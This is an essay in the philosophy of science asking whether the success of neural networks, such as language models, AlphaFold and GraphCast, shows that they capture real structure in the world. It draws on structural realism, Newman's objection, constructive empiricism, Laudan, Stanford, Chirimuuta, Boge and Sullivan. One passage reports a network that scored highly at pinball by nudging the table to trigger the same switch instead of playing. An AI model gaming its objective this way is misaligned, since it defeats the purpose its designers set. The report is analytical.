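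A model can capture more or less of this structure. Ptolemy's Earth-centred astronomy captured some of it, since it predicted the positions of the planets fairly well. Kepler's put the Sun at the centre and the orbits of Venus and Mercury inside the Earth's, which implies that both planets show phases like the Moon's. Newton added the force that keeps the planets in orbit. Ladyman and Nefdt place language models somewhere between Ptolemy and Kepler.

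Their evidence comes from experiments on particular features of language. In English, a verb agrees with its subject, not with the nearest noun, as in "the keys to the cabinet are on the table". In 2016, Linzen and colleagues trained a network to predict whether the verb should be singular or plural. It was right 99% of the time, and 82% of the time even with as many as four misleading nouns between subject and verb. A network that relied on the nearest noun would do much worse. But they trained the network on this specific task, so the result shows that a network can learn the structure from examples. It does not show whether training to predict the next word would be enough.

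Manning and colleagues studied BERT, a language model that learned by filling in missing words. No single attention head, a component that relates words to each other, recovered the grammar of whole sentences. The best head found 34.5% of the grammatical links between words, while a crude rule based on word order found 26.3%. Some heads, though, were very good at finding one kind of link. This is better evidence of structure than fluent text would be, but it doesn't show that the model relies on those heads.

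Csaba Veres prefers to call language models "corpus models", because they model the texts they learned from and inherit the biases of those texts. Ladyman and Nefdt reply that the texts are a sample of language, so the structure of the texts cannot be completely independent of the structure of language. Gabe Dupre objects that many linguists want to explain the grammar in speakers' minds, while what people write also reflects their memory limits, slips and purposes. Ladyman and Nefdt mostly concede Dupre's point about mechanisms. They compare language models to early thermometers, which gave reliable readings decades before anyone had a successful theory of temperature.

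This position is reasonable, but inferring structure from success shows less than it seems to. Ladyman and Nefdt write that a body of text must have modal structure or nobody could predict it, because that is what they mean by the term. In the weakest sense, then, a model that keeps predicting well captures modal structure more or less by definition. It takes further evidence, such as the experiments on agreement, to show that a model is like Kepler's, which described how the planets actually move, rather than Ptolemy's, which only predicted their positions well.

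Ladyman is also working on a general account of machine-learning models. In *The Modelling Structure of AI-Based Science*, Ratti, Ladyman and Termine (2026) treat them as technical artifacts and distinguish five levels of abstraction to explain what these models can represent. Termine, Ratti and Alessandro Facchini had already argued, in *Machine learning and theory-ladenness*, that people build such models with little regard for theories in the field where they are used. If they are right, a match between a network and its target usually has to come from the data, since the designers did not build it in.

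### Relations that hold across environments

Lopez-Paz, a researcher at Meta, thinks machine learning should deliberately aim to capture relations. A language model learns to give high probability to whatever is frequent in its training text, including falsehoods that are often repeated. He proposes looking instead for what stays the same when circumstances change, and cites Fresnel's equations to argue that the things worth finding are laws and mechanisms rather than objects.

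One of his examples is a small statistical model, which we can think of as a river. Rainfall raises the river, and a gauge measures its height. All quantities are differences from their averages:

height = rainfall + disturbance

gauge reading = height + error

Rainfall and the disturbance both have a typical size e, which differs from region to region, while the gauge's error has a typical size of 1 in every region. To predict the height from rainfall alone, we should multiply the rainfall by 1 in every region. To predict it from the gauge alone, we should multiply the reading by e²/(e² + ½), which is 0.67 where e is 1 and 0.02 where e is 0.1. The causal relation, between rainfall and height, is therefore the invariant one.

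But someone who only has data from a region where e is 1 would do best to average the rainfall and the gauge reading. The table gives the average squared error of both rules.

| Region | Rainfall alone | Average of rainfall and gauge |
|---|---|---|
| e = 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.25 |
| e = 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| e = 3 | 9 | 2.5 |

Ordinary training in the middle region would choose the second rule, which has half the first rule's error there but 25 times its error in the calm region. This supports Lopez-Paz's point that minimising training error can lead away from the relation that produces the data. But the second rule also has the lower error in the rough region, where it has never been tried. A model can therefore succeed in a new environment without having found the invariant relation.

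In 2019 Lopez-Paz and three colleagues proposed a training method that looks for internal states from which the same final rule is best in every training environment. Lopez-Paz acknowledges that little evidence shows it beats ordinary training. He now suggests asking a language model the same question from several perspectives, for example as three kinds of medical specialist, and keeping what the answers have in common. He only sketches this procedure and notes that it cannot catch errors found throughout the model's training text.

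Another question is which changes a relation should survive. A relation can hold across regions but fail when somebody builds a dam. Lopez-Paz follows the philosopher Robert Nozick, who thought that scientists discover which changes matter as they discover the facts. That seems true of science, but it means nobody can give a training program the right list of changes in advance.

Lopez-Paz may be unusual among machine-learning researchers in openly endorsing structural realism. In *Bridging Philosophy and Machine Learning*, Culcu (2025) tried to classify such researchers' implicit positions. Culcu first considered whether a paper treats the parts of a network as mere nodes in a web of relations. If not, the next question was whether it treats structure as something researchers discover or something they impose. If they discover it, the last question was whether that structure is a pattern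 in the world or an abstract mathematical object. Culcu found 27 papers in a search and narrowed them to five. Culcu classified three as structural idealism, the view that people impose structure on experience, two as different kinds of structuralism, and none as structural realism.

Culcu's sample of five papers is too small to support the conclusion that the field overwhelmingly treats networks as tools that construct useful representations. If a third of all papers in the field were structural realist, a random sample of five would include none of them 13% of the time. Culcu's sample also wasn't random, because Culcu chose papers partly for being easy to follow, and one person did all the coding. Culcu places Zachary Lipton's essay on interpretability under idealism because of a passage about why people want explanations, which has little to do with where a network's structure comes from.

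### Newman's objection

In 1928 the mathematician Max Newman argued that having the same structure as the target is hardly an achievement. He was responding to Bertrand Russell's claim that we can know only the structure of the physical world.

Newman's argument relies on the logician's definition of a relation as the set of pairs for which it holds. "Father of", for example, is the set of all pairs of a father and his child. Two collections of objects have the same structure if their objects can be matched one to one so that objects in one collection are related exactly when their matches in the other are related.

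A network might have four internal states, the numbers 0.1, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.9, ordered by size. Here are two ways to match them with four cities.

| Internal state | First matching | Second matching |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Lisbon | Paris |
| 0.4 | Madrid | Lisbon |
| 0.6 | Paris | Berlin |
| 0.9 | Berlin | Madrid |

In the first matching, "smaller than" among the states corresponds to "further west than" among the cities, so the network seems to have captured some geography. The second matching looks like a jumble, but in it "smaller than" corresponds exactly to "comes earlier in the list Paris, Lisbon, Berlin, Madrid". This is also a valid relation between the cities, made up of six pairs.

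The same trick works for any matching and any four objects. Four objects form 16 ordered pairs, counting each object paired with itself, and any set of these pairs is a relation. There are therefore 2¹⁶ = 65,536 relations among the cities, nearly all of them unnamed. The claim that some relation among the cities has the same structure as the network's states could be false only if there were fewer than four cities.

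William Demopoulos and Michael Friedman drew out the consequence for structural realism in 1985. Suppose we remove every mention of electrons and charge from a theory and claim only that there are some things and relations that fit together in a certain way. If the theory is consistent, its observable predictions are correct and the world contains enough objects, the rewritten version is automatically true. The structural realist wanted to believe more than the predictions, but the extra belief turns out to be only about how many things there are. The same argument would reduce the claim that a network's states mirror the target to the claim that the network predicts well. A related result is that we can map any algorithm onto a network if any mapping is allowed.

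### What the replies cost

Votsis replies in *Is Structure Not Enough?* that even if structural claims are trivial in Newman's sense, they may still be informative. An example that Frigg and Votsis take from Quine helps explain how. Every creature with a heart has a kidney, and vice versa, so a list of these creatures does not tell us which of the two properties somebody had in mind. But the list does rule out having a pharynx, because some flatworms have a pharynx and no heart.

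This works if we already know which objects are on the list, and with a network we often do. The internal state for Paris is the one the network computes when its input is "Paris", so nobody is free to choose it. If that state is 0.1 and Lisbon's is 0.4, the order of the states cannot be the order from west to east. But the order of the states still corresponds to the arbitrary list, so we also need some restriction on which relations count.

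One proposal is to count only natural relations, such as distance or direction, and exclude made-up lists. Joseph Melia and Juha Saatsi suggested this kind of restriction in 2006. It gives the right result for the cities, but it requires knowing which relations are natural, which is more than knowing structure. Demopoulos adds that theories can include important claims about relations that are not natural. The restriction is particularly awkward for AI, because a network might be most valuable when it has found a regularity that scientists have no concept for yet and that would look to them like an arbitrary list.

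Chakravartty (2016), in *Structuralism as a form of scientific realism*, restricts the claim to causal relations. He takes structures to be relations between properties that dispose things to behave in particular ways, as charge disposes particles to attract or repel each other. The order of the list of cities doesn't count as structure in this sense, because being earlier on the list has no effect on anything. But knowing how something is disposed to behave means knowing a good deal about the thing itself, which weakens the contrast between relations and things. The restriction also excludes much of what language models learn, if Ladyman and Nefdt are right that these models capture regularities without the causes behind them. Ladyman instead answers Newman by arguing that a relation is more than a set of pairs, because it includes what would happen in other circumstances. Anti-realists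 will ask how anyone could establish that from finite data.

The remaining reply concerns the model rather than its target. Mallory, in *Formats of representation in large language models*, holds that a relation between internal states represents something only if the network has an operation that uses that relation. Attention heads have such an operation. They compare two lists of numbers by multiplying matching entries and adding the results, so (2, 1) and (3, −1) give 6 − 1 = 5. The relation between the lists thus affects what the network does next. Older recurrent networks compress everything they have read into a single list and, in Mallory's view, have no such operation. The same arrangement of states could therefore represent relations in one network but not in another.

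Suppose our four-state network answers the question "Which of these two cities is further west?" by choosing the one with the smaller number. It gets all six pairs right with the first matching but only three with the second, which is no better than guessing. Of the 24 ways to match the states with the cities, only one gives six correct answers. If we count only relations that the network uses successfully, we exclude the arbitrary relations that Newman's argument allows, and we do not have to decide beforehand which relations are natural.

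The drawback is that success alone no longer settles whether a network has captured real structure. A network that had memorised the six answers would do equally well, and to tell the two apart we would have to examine what each one computes. Memorising takes more storage as the number of cities grows. A hundred cities make 4,950 pairs, whereas a hundred numbers in the right order are enough to answer every question. Dennett's test measures this sort of saving in storage. But a large network may have room for all 4,950 answers, so we could not assume that it had found the shorter method.

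## The view that success shows only a useful fit

Many philosophers think that any successful theory, not only a network that memorises, could give the right answers without having the right structure. They take success as a reason to expect a theory or network to keep fitting what we observe, but not as a reason to believe anything further about the world.

### Van Fraassen and saving the phenomena

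The best-known version is constructive empiricism, which van Fraassen set out in *The Scientific Image* (1980). A theory saves the phenomena, or is empirically adequate, if everything it implies about observable things and events is true. *The ‘Miracle Argument’ For Scientific Realism* points out that every true theory is empirically adequate, but the reverse need not hold.

This standard is still demanding because it covers every observable event, including future events and those nobody observes. Ptolemy's second-century theory of the Moon gave its direction in the sky fairly well. But the theory also implied that the Moon's distance varied between about 34 and 64 Earth radii, so the Moon should sometimes look nearly twice as wide as at other times. Its apparent width never varies that much, so the theory did not save the phenomena.

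Van Fraassen calls someone who believes no more than this a scientific agnostic, and someone who believes that the theories she accepts are true a scientific gnostic. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructive Empiricism*, he claims that the gnostic's beliefs go beyond what science requires, but not that she misunderstands science.

Some AI outputs describe things people can observe and others don't, so his distinction doesn't match the one between a network's outputs and its internal states. GraphCast's outputs include wind and temperature near the ground, which people can feel, while AlphaFold 2's are the positions of atoms, which nobody can see unaided. A constructive empiricist could use AlphaFold 2 every day while believing only that its outputs will agree with what laboratory instruments show.

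Realists object that the line between observable and unobservable is arbitrary. We see things through windows, spectacles and microscopes, and there is no obvious point in this series where seeing stops. Van Fraassen replies that a vague line can still have clear cases on both sides. Realists also point out that the agnostic already takes a risk by believing what a theory says about all observable events, since nobody has checked them all. They ask why she doesn't also believe what it says about unobservable things. He answers that taking one risk doesn't oblige anyone to take a bigger one.

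Van Fraassen argued that theories succeed because scientists drop the ones that fail, and he compared this to natural selection. Saint Augustine thought that a mouse runs from a cat because it perceives the cat as its enemy, whereas a Darwinist says that mice which did not run have left no descendants. Van Fraassen's explanation concedes more to realists than it may seem to, since he wrote that the surviving theories had "latched on to actual regularities in nature". Similarly, a mouse that runs from cats but not from cows has to detect some real difference between them. He and the realists disagree about whether we can infer from a theory's success what lies behind those regularities.

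### Laudan's list of successful but false theories

Laudan (1981), in *A Confutation of Convergent Realism*, argued from the history of science that a theory's success and its truth don't reliably go together. Early chemical theories of atoms were right that atoms exist but had little success for a long time. Many other theories succeeded although they described things that don't exist, such as phlogiston, the ether and the crystal spheres that supposedly carried the planets.

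Another of his examples is caloric, an invisible fluid that many scientists around 1800 identified with heat. Pierre-Simon Laplace used this theory to correct Newton's formula for the speed of sound, which gives about 280 metres per second for air at 0 °C instead of the true speed of about 331. Laplace realised that a sound wave squeezes the air too quickly for the resulting heat to escape, and the warmer air pushes back harder. For air, this multiplies Newton's figure by the square root of 1.4, which gives 331. Laplace thought that the squeezing forced hidden caloric out of the air's particles, but caloric does not exist.

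As Peter Lewis argued in 2001, a list like Laudan's can't show by itself that success is poor evidence of truth, because we also need to know how many successful theories were true. In the imaginary field of 1,600 systems we used to illustrate the no-miracles argument, a historian could list 120 that were successful but inaccurate, even though three quarters of the successful ones were accurate.

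Selective realists, including Philip Kitcher and Stathis Psillos, try to explain the cases on the list by accepting only the parts of a theory that produced its success. Laplace's calculation requires the heat to stay in the squeezed air, but it doesn't require heat to be a fluid. Physicists still accept the first assumption and have dropped the second. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Realism and Theory Change in Science* describes the general question as whether some parts of theories are more likely to survive than others. One answer is Worrall's structural realism. He expects the equations to survive, as Fresnel's did.

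The philosopher Kyle Stanford objects that this is too easy with hindsight. We know which parts of the old theories we still believe, so we credit those parts with the theories' success. Scientists at the time often couldn't tell which parts would last. Maxwell, for example, wrote that there could be no doubt that a material substance filled the space between the planets. We could also be wrong about which parts of our own theories to trust.

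Selective realists can answer that we don't always need hindsight. Anyone in Laplace's time could have gone through his calculation and checked whether any step relied on heat being a fluid. With networks, researchers can also run a test that wasn't possible with Laplace's reasoning: they can erase an internal state and see whether the predictions get worse.

### Theories that nobody has thought of

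Stanford's own argument, in *Exceeding Our Grasp* (2006), is that scientists usually choose a theory by eliminating its rivals, which works only if the true theory was among those they considered. In 1868, for example, Darwin proposed that every part of the body sheds tiny particles, which collect in the reproductive organs and pass to the offspring. On this theory, a child's nose resembles its mother's because particles from her nose helped to form it. We now think the noses are alike because both developed from copies of the same hereditary material. According to Stanford, this alternative never occurred to Darwin, although it fitted his evidence just as well.

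Stanford thinks that this has happened so often that we should expect it to be happening now. Ludwig Fahrbach replied to historical arguments of this kind that most scientific work ever done dates from after 1950, and that the most successful theories of that period have been very stable. The older cases may therefore be a poor guide. This reply is reasonable for the theory that matter consists of atoms, which many independent kinds of experiment support, but it helps much less with a recently trained network.

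Training doesn't necessarily reduce the problem, even though it searches through functions that no scientist would think of. It stops when it finds one that fits, without showing how many others would have fitted equally well. Formal mathematical results about such rivals make Stanford's worry more precise for networks than for theories.

### Epicycles

Ptolemy's theory of the planets is the usual example of a theory that fits observations well but is false. Mars normally drifts eastward against the stars, but about every two years it reverses and moves westward for some weeks. Ptolemy explained this by having Mars travel around a small circle, the epicycle, whose centre travels around a large circle. The Earth stands still near the centre of the large circle. When Mars is on the inner part of the epicycle, it moves backwards faster than the epicycle moves forwards, so it appears from Earth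 to move westward.

With the Earth at the centre and both motions steady, the position of the planet is

x = R cos(at) + r cos(bt)

y = R sin(at) + r sin(bt)

where R and r are the radii of the large and small circles, and a and b are their speeds. We can put a third circle on the second, and so on. With enough circles we can approximate any smooth path that repeats itself.

We can see why by using only circles that make a whole number of turns per period, in either direction. To find the size of the circle that makes k turns, we can imagine watching the planet's path from a turntable that also makes k turns per period. From there, that circle appears to stand still. The other circles still appear to make a whole number of turns, so their contributions average to zero over a full period. The planet's average position, seen from the turntable, therefore gives the radius and starting angle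 of the circle that makes k turns.

We also need the leftover circles to be small. If we choose the unit of time so that one period lasts 2π, a point that makes k turns per period on a circle of radius r has an acceleration of k²r. Applying the same averaging trick to the path's acceleration, we find that k²r is at most A, the greatest acceleration anywhere on the path. So r is at most A/k², and the radii of all the circles that make more than N turns, in either direction, add up to less than 2A/N. We can therefore make the error from leaving those circles out as small as we like by using more circles.

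Epicycles can fit even a square path, although its corners aren't smooth. A circle with an epicycle one ninth its size, which turns backwards three times for each turn of the large circle, gives a square with rounded corners. Adding smaller circles sharpens the corners. An astronomer who could use any number of circles could have fitted a planet that travelled in a square, so the fit would have been no evidence that anything in the sky moved in circles. Kelvin's tide-predicting machine uses much the same mathematics, and it has no part that represents the moving water.

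### Networks that can fit anything

A similar theorem holds for neural networks. In 1989 George Cybenko, and separately Kurt Hornik, Maxwell Stinchcombe and Halbert White, proved versions of what is now called the universal approximation theorem. With enough units in a single layer between input and output, a network can approximate any continuous function over a limited range of inputs as closely as we like.

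This is easy to see for a network with one input. Let u(z) be the rule that turns negative numbers into zero and leaves the rest unchanged. Each unit can add one bend to a line. For example, the function

f(x) = 2u(x) − 3u(x − 1) + u(x − 2)

rises from 0 to 2 as x goes from 0 to 1, falls to 1 at x = 2 and then stays level. The numbers 2, −3 and 1 are simply the changes of slope at the three bends. With more units we can join more dots, and if the dots are close enough together, the joined-up line stays as close as we like to the continuous curve they lie on.

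We therefore know before looking at any data that some network will fit it. The existence of a good fit is no more evidence about how proteins fold than the square path was about the sky. But the theorem guarantees only that suitable weights exist, not that training will find them or that the network will be right about inputs between the training examples or outside their range. A network flexible enough to fit anything could have given almost any output for those inputs, so its success on new cases needs further explanation.

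Ptolemy's success also needs an explanation, because he used only a few circles. To predict an outer planet's position along the zodiac, he used one epicycle, one off-centre large circle and an extra point from which the motion along the large circle would look steady. This worked well enough for astronomers to use his tables for over a thousand years.

We watch Mars from a moving planet, so the direction in which we see it depends on its position relative to the Sun minus the Earth's. Both planets' orbits are nearly circular. Ptolemy's large circle corresponds to Mars's orbit, and his epicycle corresponds to the Earth's. If that is right, the ratio of his two circles' sizes should match that of the two orbits.

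| Planet | Ptolemy's epicycle divided by his large circle | Earth's orbit divided by the planet's orbit |
|---|---|---|
| Mars | 0.658 | 0.656 |
| Jupiter | 0.192 | 0.192 |
| Saturn | 0.108 | 0.105 |

This is a very strong case for selective realism, because the part of Ptolemy's model that produced his success corresponded closely to something real. But it also supports Stanford's view, because Ptolemy thought the Earth didn't move and had no idea that he had measured its orbit.

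Pierre Duhem, a physicist and historian, portrayed the ancient astronomers as anti-realists who treated epicycles as mere devices for calculation. He relied mainly on the philosopher Proclus as evidence. *Historical Consolation for the Relativist* reports the historian Lloyd's reply that Proclus doubted epicycles partly because they clashed with his belief that the heavenly spheres were continuous. Proclus was therefore using a belief about what the heavens were really like to decide which parts of astronomy not to take literally.

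### Why mathematics works in physics

In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Mathematics in the Natural Sciences* (1960), the physicist Eugene Wigner argued that nobody had a good explanation for why mathematics describes nature so well. Mathematicians develop many of their concepts because they find them interesting or beautiful, and physicists then find that the same concepts describe nature. One of Wigner's examples was the law of gravity, which Newton could check only to within about 4% but which later proved accurate to less than a ten-thousandth of a percent.

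Wigner was cautious about realism, though people often take his examples as support for it. He mentioned Ptolemy's epicycles and Bohr's early model of the atom as false theories that give amazingly accurate results. Since we don't know why our theories work so well, he wrote, "their accuracy may not prove their truth and consistency".

One reply to the puzzle is that physicists choose problems that suit their mathematics. They began with planets, which move through nearly empty space and hardly disturb one another. Chirimuuta (2024), in *The Brain Abstracted*, gives the contrasting example of a banknote dropped from a high building into a city square. Classical mechanics can't predict where it will land, but nobody counts this against the theory. She suggests that people can both predict and understand only a limited range of systems, those that are simple enough or easy enough to simplify.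 Scientists have worked intensively on these systems for centuries, which may have led them to think that all of nature is like that.

This explains why mathematics seems to succeed everywhere we look, but it doesn't fully answer Wigner. Newton's choice of a problem that suited his mathematics could explain a law accurate to 4%, but not why the same law turned out to be tens of thousands of times more accurate than his evidence for it. A realist can simply say that Newton's law is very nearly true of the planets.

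Otávio Bueno and Mark Colyvan give a more detailed account of how people apply mathematics in *An Inferential Conception of the Application of Mathematics* (2011). On their account, we translate a situation into mathematics, calculate, and translate the result back. Not all of the mathematics used in the calculation has to correspond to something in the world.

Suppose you stand on a ledge 15 metres above the ground and throw a ball upwards at 10 metres per second. If we round the acceleration due to gravity to 10 metres per second squared, the height of the ball after t seconds is 15 + 10t − 5t². This is zero when t is 3, which is when the ball lands, and when t is −1. The second solution would put the ball on the ground one second before you threw it, when it was in your hand. We discard that solution because we know about the throw, which the equation doesn't describe.

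The same three steps apply to AlphaFold 2. People turn an amino acid sequence into numbers, the network calculates, and people read the output as a shape. If the calculation can contain surplus mathematics even in a problem about a ball, we shouldn't assume that each of the network's internal states corresponds to something in the protein.

But mathematics that seems surplus sometimes turns out to describe something real. In 1928 Paul Dirac found an equation for the electron that also had solutions with negative energy, which seemed to make no physical sense. He eventually used them to predict a new particle with the electron's mass and the opposite charge, and Carl Anderson discovered it in 1932. Bueno and Colyvan's account allows for this, since it leaves open which parts of the mathematics correspond to something. Their account counts against inferring from correct answers that the whole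 calculation mirrors the world, but it doesn't favour anti-realism over selective realism.

### Chirimuuta on simplified models

Chirimuuta writes mainly about the brain, which has about 85 billion neurons and never does exactly the same thing twice. Scientists can describe it only by simplifying, and she argues that a simplified model's success depends partly on the brain and partly on the purposes and methods of the people who made the model.

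One of Chirimuuta's examples is a model of edge detection that David Marr and Shimon Ullman published in 1981. The model blurs an image and then calculates how sharply the brightness changes from place to place. Its output peaks at the edges of objects, and so does the average activity of certain cells in a cat's visual system. But the cells respond more strongly to a light edge than to a dark one, while the model responds equally to both. Marr treated this difference as noise. Chirimuuta thinks another scientist could just as reasonably have treated it as part of the signal and written a different equation.

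She concludes that the model and the cells share an "ideal pattern", which depends on the scientists' choices as well as on the cells. She contrasts this with Dennett's real patterns, which she takes to exist independently of the people who describe them. Van Fraassen makes the related argument in *Science as Representation* (2004) that representation is selective, may have to distort even the features it selects, and is adequate only for a particular purpose.

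Researchers also simplify their experiments, which can help create the conditions in which their models work. In the classic studies of the visual cortex, researchers showed striped patterns and other simple images to anaesthetised animals and recorded from one cell at a time. Simple models predicted the cells' responses fairly well under these conditions but failed when researchers used natural images.

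Chirimuuta calls her position haptic realism, after the sense of touch. She thinks science is like handling something, where we learn about the object by pushing and squeezing it, whereas we often think of knowledge as like sight, which leaves its object alone. She accepts that the object limits which simplifications will work, so she doesn't claim that scientists make their patterns up. But she denies that we can separate the object's contribution from ours. Her later summary, *Making Things Simple, Making Simple Things*, uses the success of science to argue against traditional realism. Scientists succeed with models in which they deliberately misdescribe their targets, so she doubts that success depends on describing things as they are in themselves.

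The best realist reply is that choosing what to describe is different from creating it. Marr could ignore the stronger response to light edges, but he couldn't have made the cells respond more strongly to dark ones. The peaks at the edges were there before he modeled them. Chirimuuta would answer that the peaks appear in averages over messy recordings, and that scientists decide how to take the averages. This seems to me a matter of degree, because some patterns survive almost any reasonable way of averaging, while others appear only if we choose the right one.

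 We can test this by averaging in several ways and seeing which patterns remain.

Deep networks predict the responses of visual cells to natural images and films much better than the simple models did. Chirimuuta doesn't take this as evidence that the networks resemble the brain. Similar networks predict well in molecular biology and meteorology, where she thinks it would make no sense to claim that they resemble what they model. She attributes their success to their huge numbers of adjustable weights, large amounts of data, and engineering techniques that stop them from fitting noise.

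This is a good argument against inferring that a network is built like a brain, but it doesn't rule out a less obvious match, such as the quasi-representations GraphCast may contain. The techniques that stop a network from fitting noise work only if the data contain regularities that hold in new cases, so their success also needs explaining.

Chirimuuta also discusses a 2019 experiment by Pouya Bashivan, Kohitij Kar and James DiCarlo. They used a network to predict the activity of cells in V4, a visual area of the monkey brain, and then to design images that would make the cells respond as strongly as possible. The images controlled the cells much better than earlier methods had. The researchers described this as a test of useful, causal "understanding". Chirimuuta objects that they had redefined understanding as control, since the experiment gave nobody a better grasp of what the cells do.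 She may be right about the researchers' understanding, but successful control is still some evidence that the network captured something real about the cells.

### Boge on networks and missing concepts

The philosopher Florian Boge argues that the weights inside a network don't represent anything the way symbols in a physicist's equation do. In the equation for a pendulum with friction, physicists use one symbol for the friction and another for the frequency, but nobody uses an individual weight to stand for anything. He considers talk of a model inside the network a metaphor for how people who interpret the network in the right way may get ideas for new models of their own.

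Realists can answer this as they answered Giere, or they can claim only that networks contain quasi-representations. Boge (2024), in *Functional Concept Proxies and the Actually Smart Hans Problem*, partly supports the second reply. He argues that networks develop functional concept proxies, which are parts or patterns of activity that function like a human concept in some tasks but not in others.

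One of his examples comes from particle physics. Chang and colleagues (2018) trained a network to pick out simulated collisions that produced a hypothetical new particle. Physicists normally do this by calculating the particle's mass from the energies and momenta of the particles it decays into. The researchers reweighted the data so that the mass no longer distinguished these collisions from the others. In one version of the simulation, the network then did no better than chance. In another, this happened only after they also removed information about the angles at which the particles flew apart.

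Boge concludes that the network's success depended on information about mass, but he doesn't think the network had the concept of mass. It had no notion of particles or decay to connect with mass, and would have failed at any task that needed those connections. Selective realists look for this kind of result because it identifies something the success depended on. But the test was less direct than erasing an internal state, because the researchers changed the data and not the network's activity.

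Networks can also succeed for bad reasons. Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic by tapping his hoof, was responding to unintended cues from the people around him. Boge describes a network that scored very highly at a pinball video game while hardly using the flippers. It nudged the table so that the ball kept passing over the same switch, which would soon have ended the game on a real table.

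He worries more about the opposite case, which he calls the Actually Smart Hans Problem. A network might rely on real features that hold across large amounts of data and are very useful for prediction, but for which people have no concepts. When Iten and colleagues trained a network to predict a pendulum's motion, they could see that one of its units tracked the friction and another the stiffness of the restoring force. They knew to compare the units with these quantities because physicists already had the concepts. If a network found something as unfamiliar as quantum spin was in 1920, nobody would know what to compare its units with.

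Unlike van Fraassen's and Laudan's worries, this one assumes that the network has found something real, which people lack the concepts to describe. It therefore does little to support anti-realism, but it makes selective realism harder to apply. Researchers could erase an internal state, see the predictions fail and conclude that the state had contributed to the network's success. But without a concept for what the state tracks, they couldn't say what this success had given them reason to believe.

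## The view that success counts only with independent evidence about the target

Some philosophers think that a network's success can support claims about the structure of the world, but only when there is independent evidence that the features the network relies on are the ones that matter in the target. On this view, two networks can predict equally well and be equally hard to interpret, yet one can teach us much more about the world than the other.

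### Sullivan on link uncertainty

Sullivan (2022) argues in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models* that a lack of scientific evidence connecting a network to its target usually limits what we can learn about the world from it more than our ignorance of how the network works does. She calls this lack of evidence "link uncertainty".

She starts with a much simpler model by the economist Thomas Schelling, who wanted to know why so many cities are racially segregated. He moved two kinds of coin, representing people of two races, around a checkerboard. If more than 70% of a coin's neighbours are of the other kind, it moves to the nearest empty square. A coin with eight neighbours stays if three of them are of its own kind, and moves if only two are. The board ends up segregated even though this rule lets coins stay in places where their kind is in the minority.

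Schelling showed how mild preferences could produce segregation without institutional racism, but not that they do so in any real city. Clark's studies in 1991 and 1992 provided limited evidence that such preferences are a real cause. This evidence made the model a better explanation of segregation, although nobody had changed the model or learned anything new about how it works. The explanation is also the same whether we run the model with coins or on a computer.

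Schelling chose his model's mechanism himself, so Clark knew what to look for. Networks are different because, as Sullivan notes in *Link Uncertainty, Implementation, and ML Opacity*, people build machine-learning models from data, not from a theory or hypothesis. Somebody has to find out what a network's features are before anyone can check whether they matter in the world, so opacity still hinders this check.

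Sullivan accepts that we need a rough idea of how a network works, but she thinks existing methods can provide one. A saliency map, for example, highlights the parts of an image that most affected the output. It can show that a network trained to tell wolves from dogs is relying on snow in the background.

### Three equally opaque networks

Sullivan compares three medical and psychological networks that are about equally opaque. Esteva and colleagues trained one of them in 2017 to recognise skin cancer in photographs, and reported that it did better than dermatologists. Doctors already knew that a mole's appearance is related to whether it is cancerous, and they use appearance to decide whether to biopsy it. Link uncertainty is therefore low, at least for white patients. The training photographs showed mostly white skin, and the network is unreliable on other skin tones.

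Deep Patient, which Miotto and colleagues published in 2016, predicts 78 diseases from medical records. The researchers trained it on data from about 700,000 patients, and it was 15% more accurate than competing methods. But it had trouble predicting uncomplicated diabetes, which should have been easy. The researchers suggested this was because doctors test for diabetes at routine check-ups, so having had the test reveals little about a patient. Sullivan takes this as a sign that the network tracks partly disease and partly doctors' decisions to order tests. She rates its link uncertainty as moderate.

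In 2018 Wang and Kosinski used a network to guess sexual orientation from photographs on dating websites. Given five photographs each of a gay man and a straight man, it picked out the gay man 91% of the time. For women the figure was 83%. The researchers thought this supported a theory that hormones before birth affect both sexual orientation and the shape of the face. But the network also relied on grooming and on how people pose, which have nothing to do with the shape of the face. Other research also counts against the theory, so link uncertainty is very high.

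Bayes's theorem helps explain why similar success can justify such different conclusions. Suppose that a network has a 90% chance of reaching a certain accuracy if it relies on features that really matter, and a 30% chance if it relies on something else. Success then raises the probability that the network relies on the right features to 75% if earlier research had put it at 50%, but only to about 14% if earlier research had put it at 5%.

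Success triples the odds in both cases, so in this example it counts for something even without a link. But we need the outside science to know whether the resulting probability is 75% or 14%.

Sullivan raises the worry that, on her own view, the explanation may come entirely from the outside evidence. Doctors knew that a mole's appearance matters before anyone trained a network on moles. She replies that a model can still help to explain something after scientists have established the link, and that the skin-cancer network might reveal visual patterns that doctors have missed. This seems right, but each new pattern would need its own evidence, because a particular speckle might not matter even though appearance does in general.

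In *Uncertainties about Link Uncertainty*, Jensen (2026) objects that Sullivan expects too much explanation from networks. She argues that the dependencies a network finds are well supported by the data, but that we don't know what causal mechanisms produce them. She calls this mechanism uncertainty and compares networks to phenomenological models, which describe how quantities vary together without explaining why. Kelvin's tide-predicting machine is roughly this kind of model of the water at a port.

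More data of the same kind may not reveal the right mechanism. McCormick (2026), in *Position*, argues that many incompatible mechanisms usually fit the complicated observational data on which machine learning does best. If so, neither accurate predictions nor a coherent explanation is enough to show that anyone has found the right one.

### Suárez's inferential account

According to Kieval, Sullivan later argued, in 2023, that networks do represent their targets, in much the same way as highly simplified models like Schelling's, whose checkerboard is not much like a city. Sullivan thinks sceptics about networks rely too much on similarity, when representation depends on how people interpret a model to draw conclusions from it. For example, a photographic negative swaps light and dark, but anyone who knows this can learn as much from it as from the print.

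Mauricio Suárez had already made inference central to representation in *An Inferential Conception of Scientific Representation* (2004), which gives two conditions that a scientific representation has to meet. People's use of the model must direct a competent user to the target, and the model must allow competent, informed users to draw specific conclusions about the target. Suárez doesn't claim that these conditions are sufficient.

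Suppose a sheet of paper stands for the sea and two pens stand for ships. By moving the pens, we can work out that the ships might collide. We could also let the pens stand for the sea and the paper for the ships, but then we couldn't work this out. Similarly, somebody could declare that an engineer's drawing of the Forth Bridge stands for Edinburgh, but nobody could learn anything specific about the city from it.

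The conclusions don't have to be true. Suárez imagines a photograph of himself waving a British flag at a royal parade. A sensible viewer might wrongly conclude that he is British. The account therefore allows for models that represent their targets badly, as any account of representation should.

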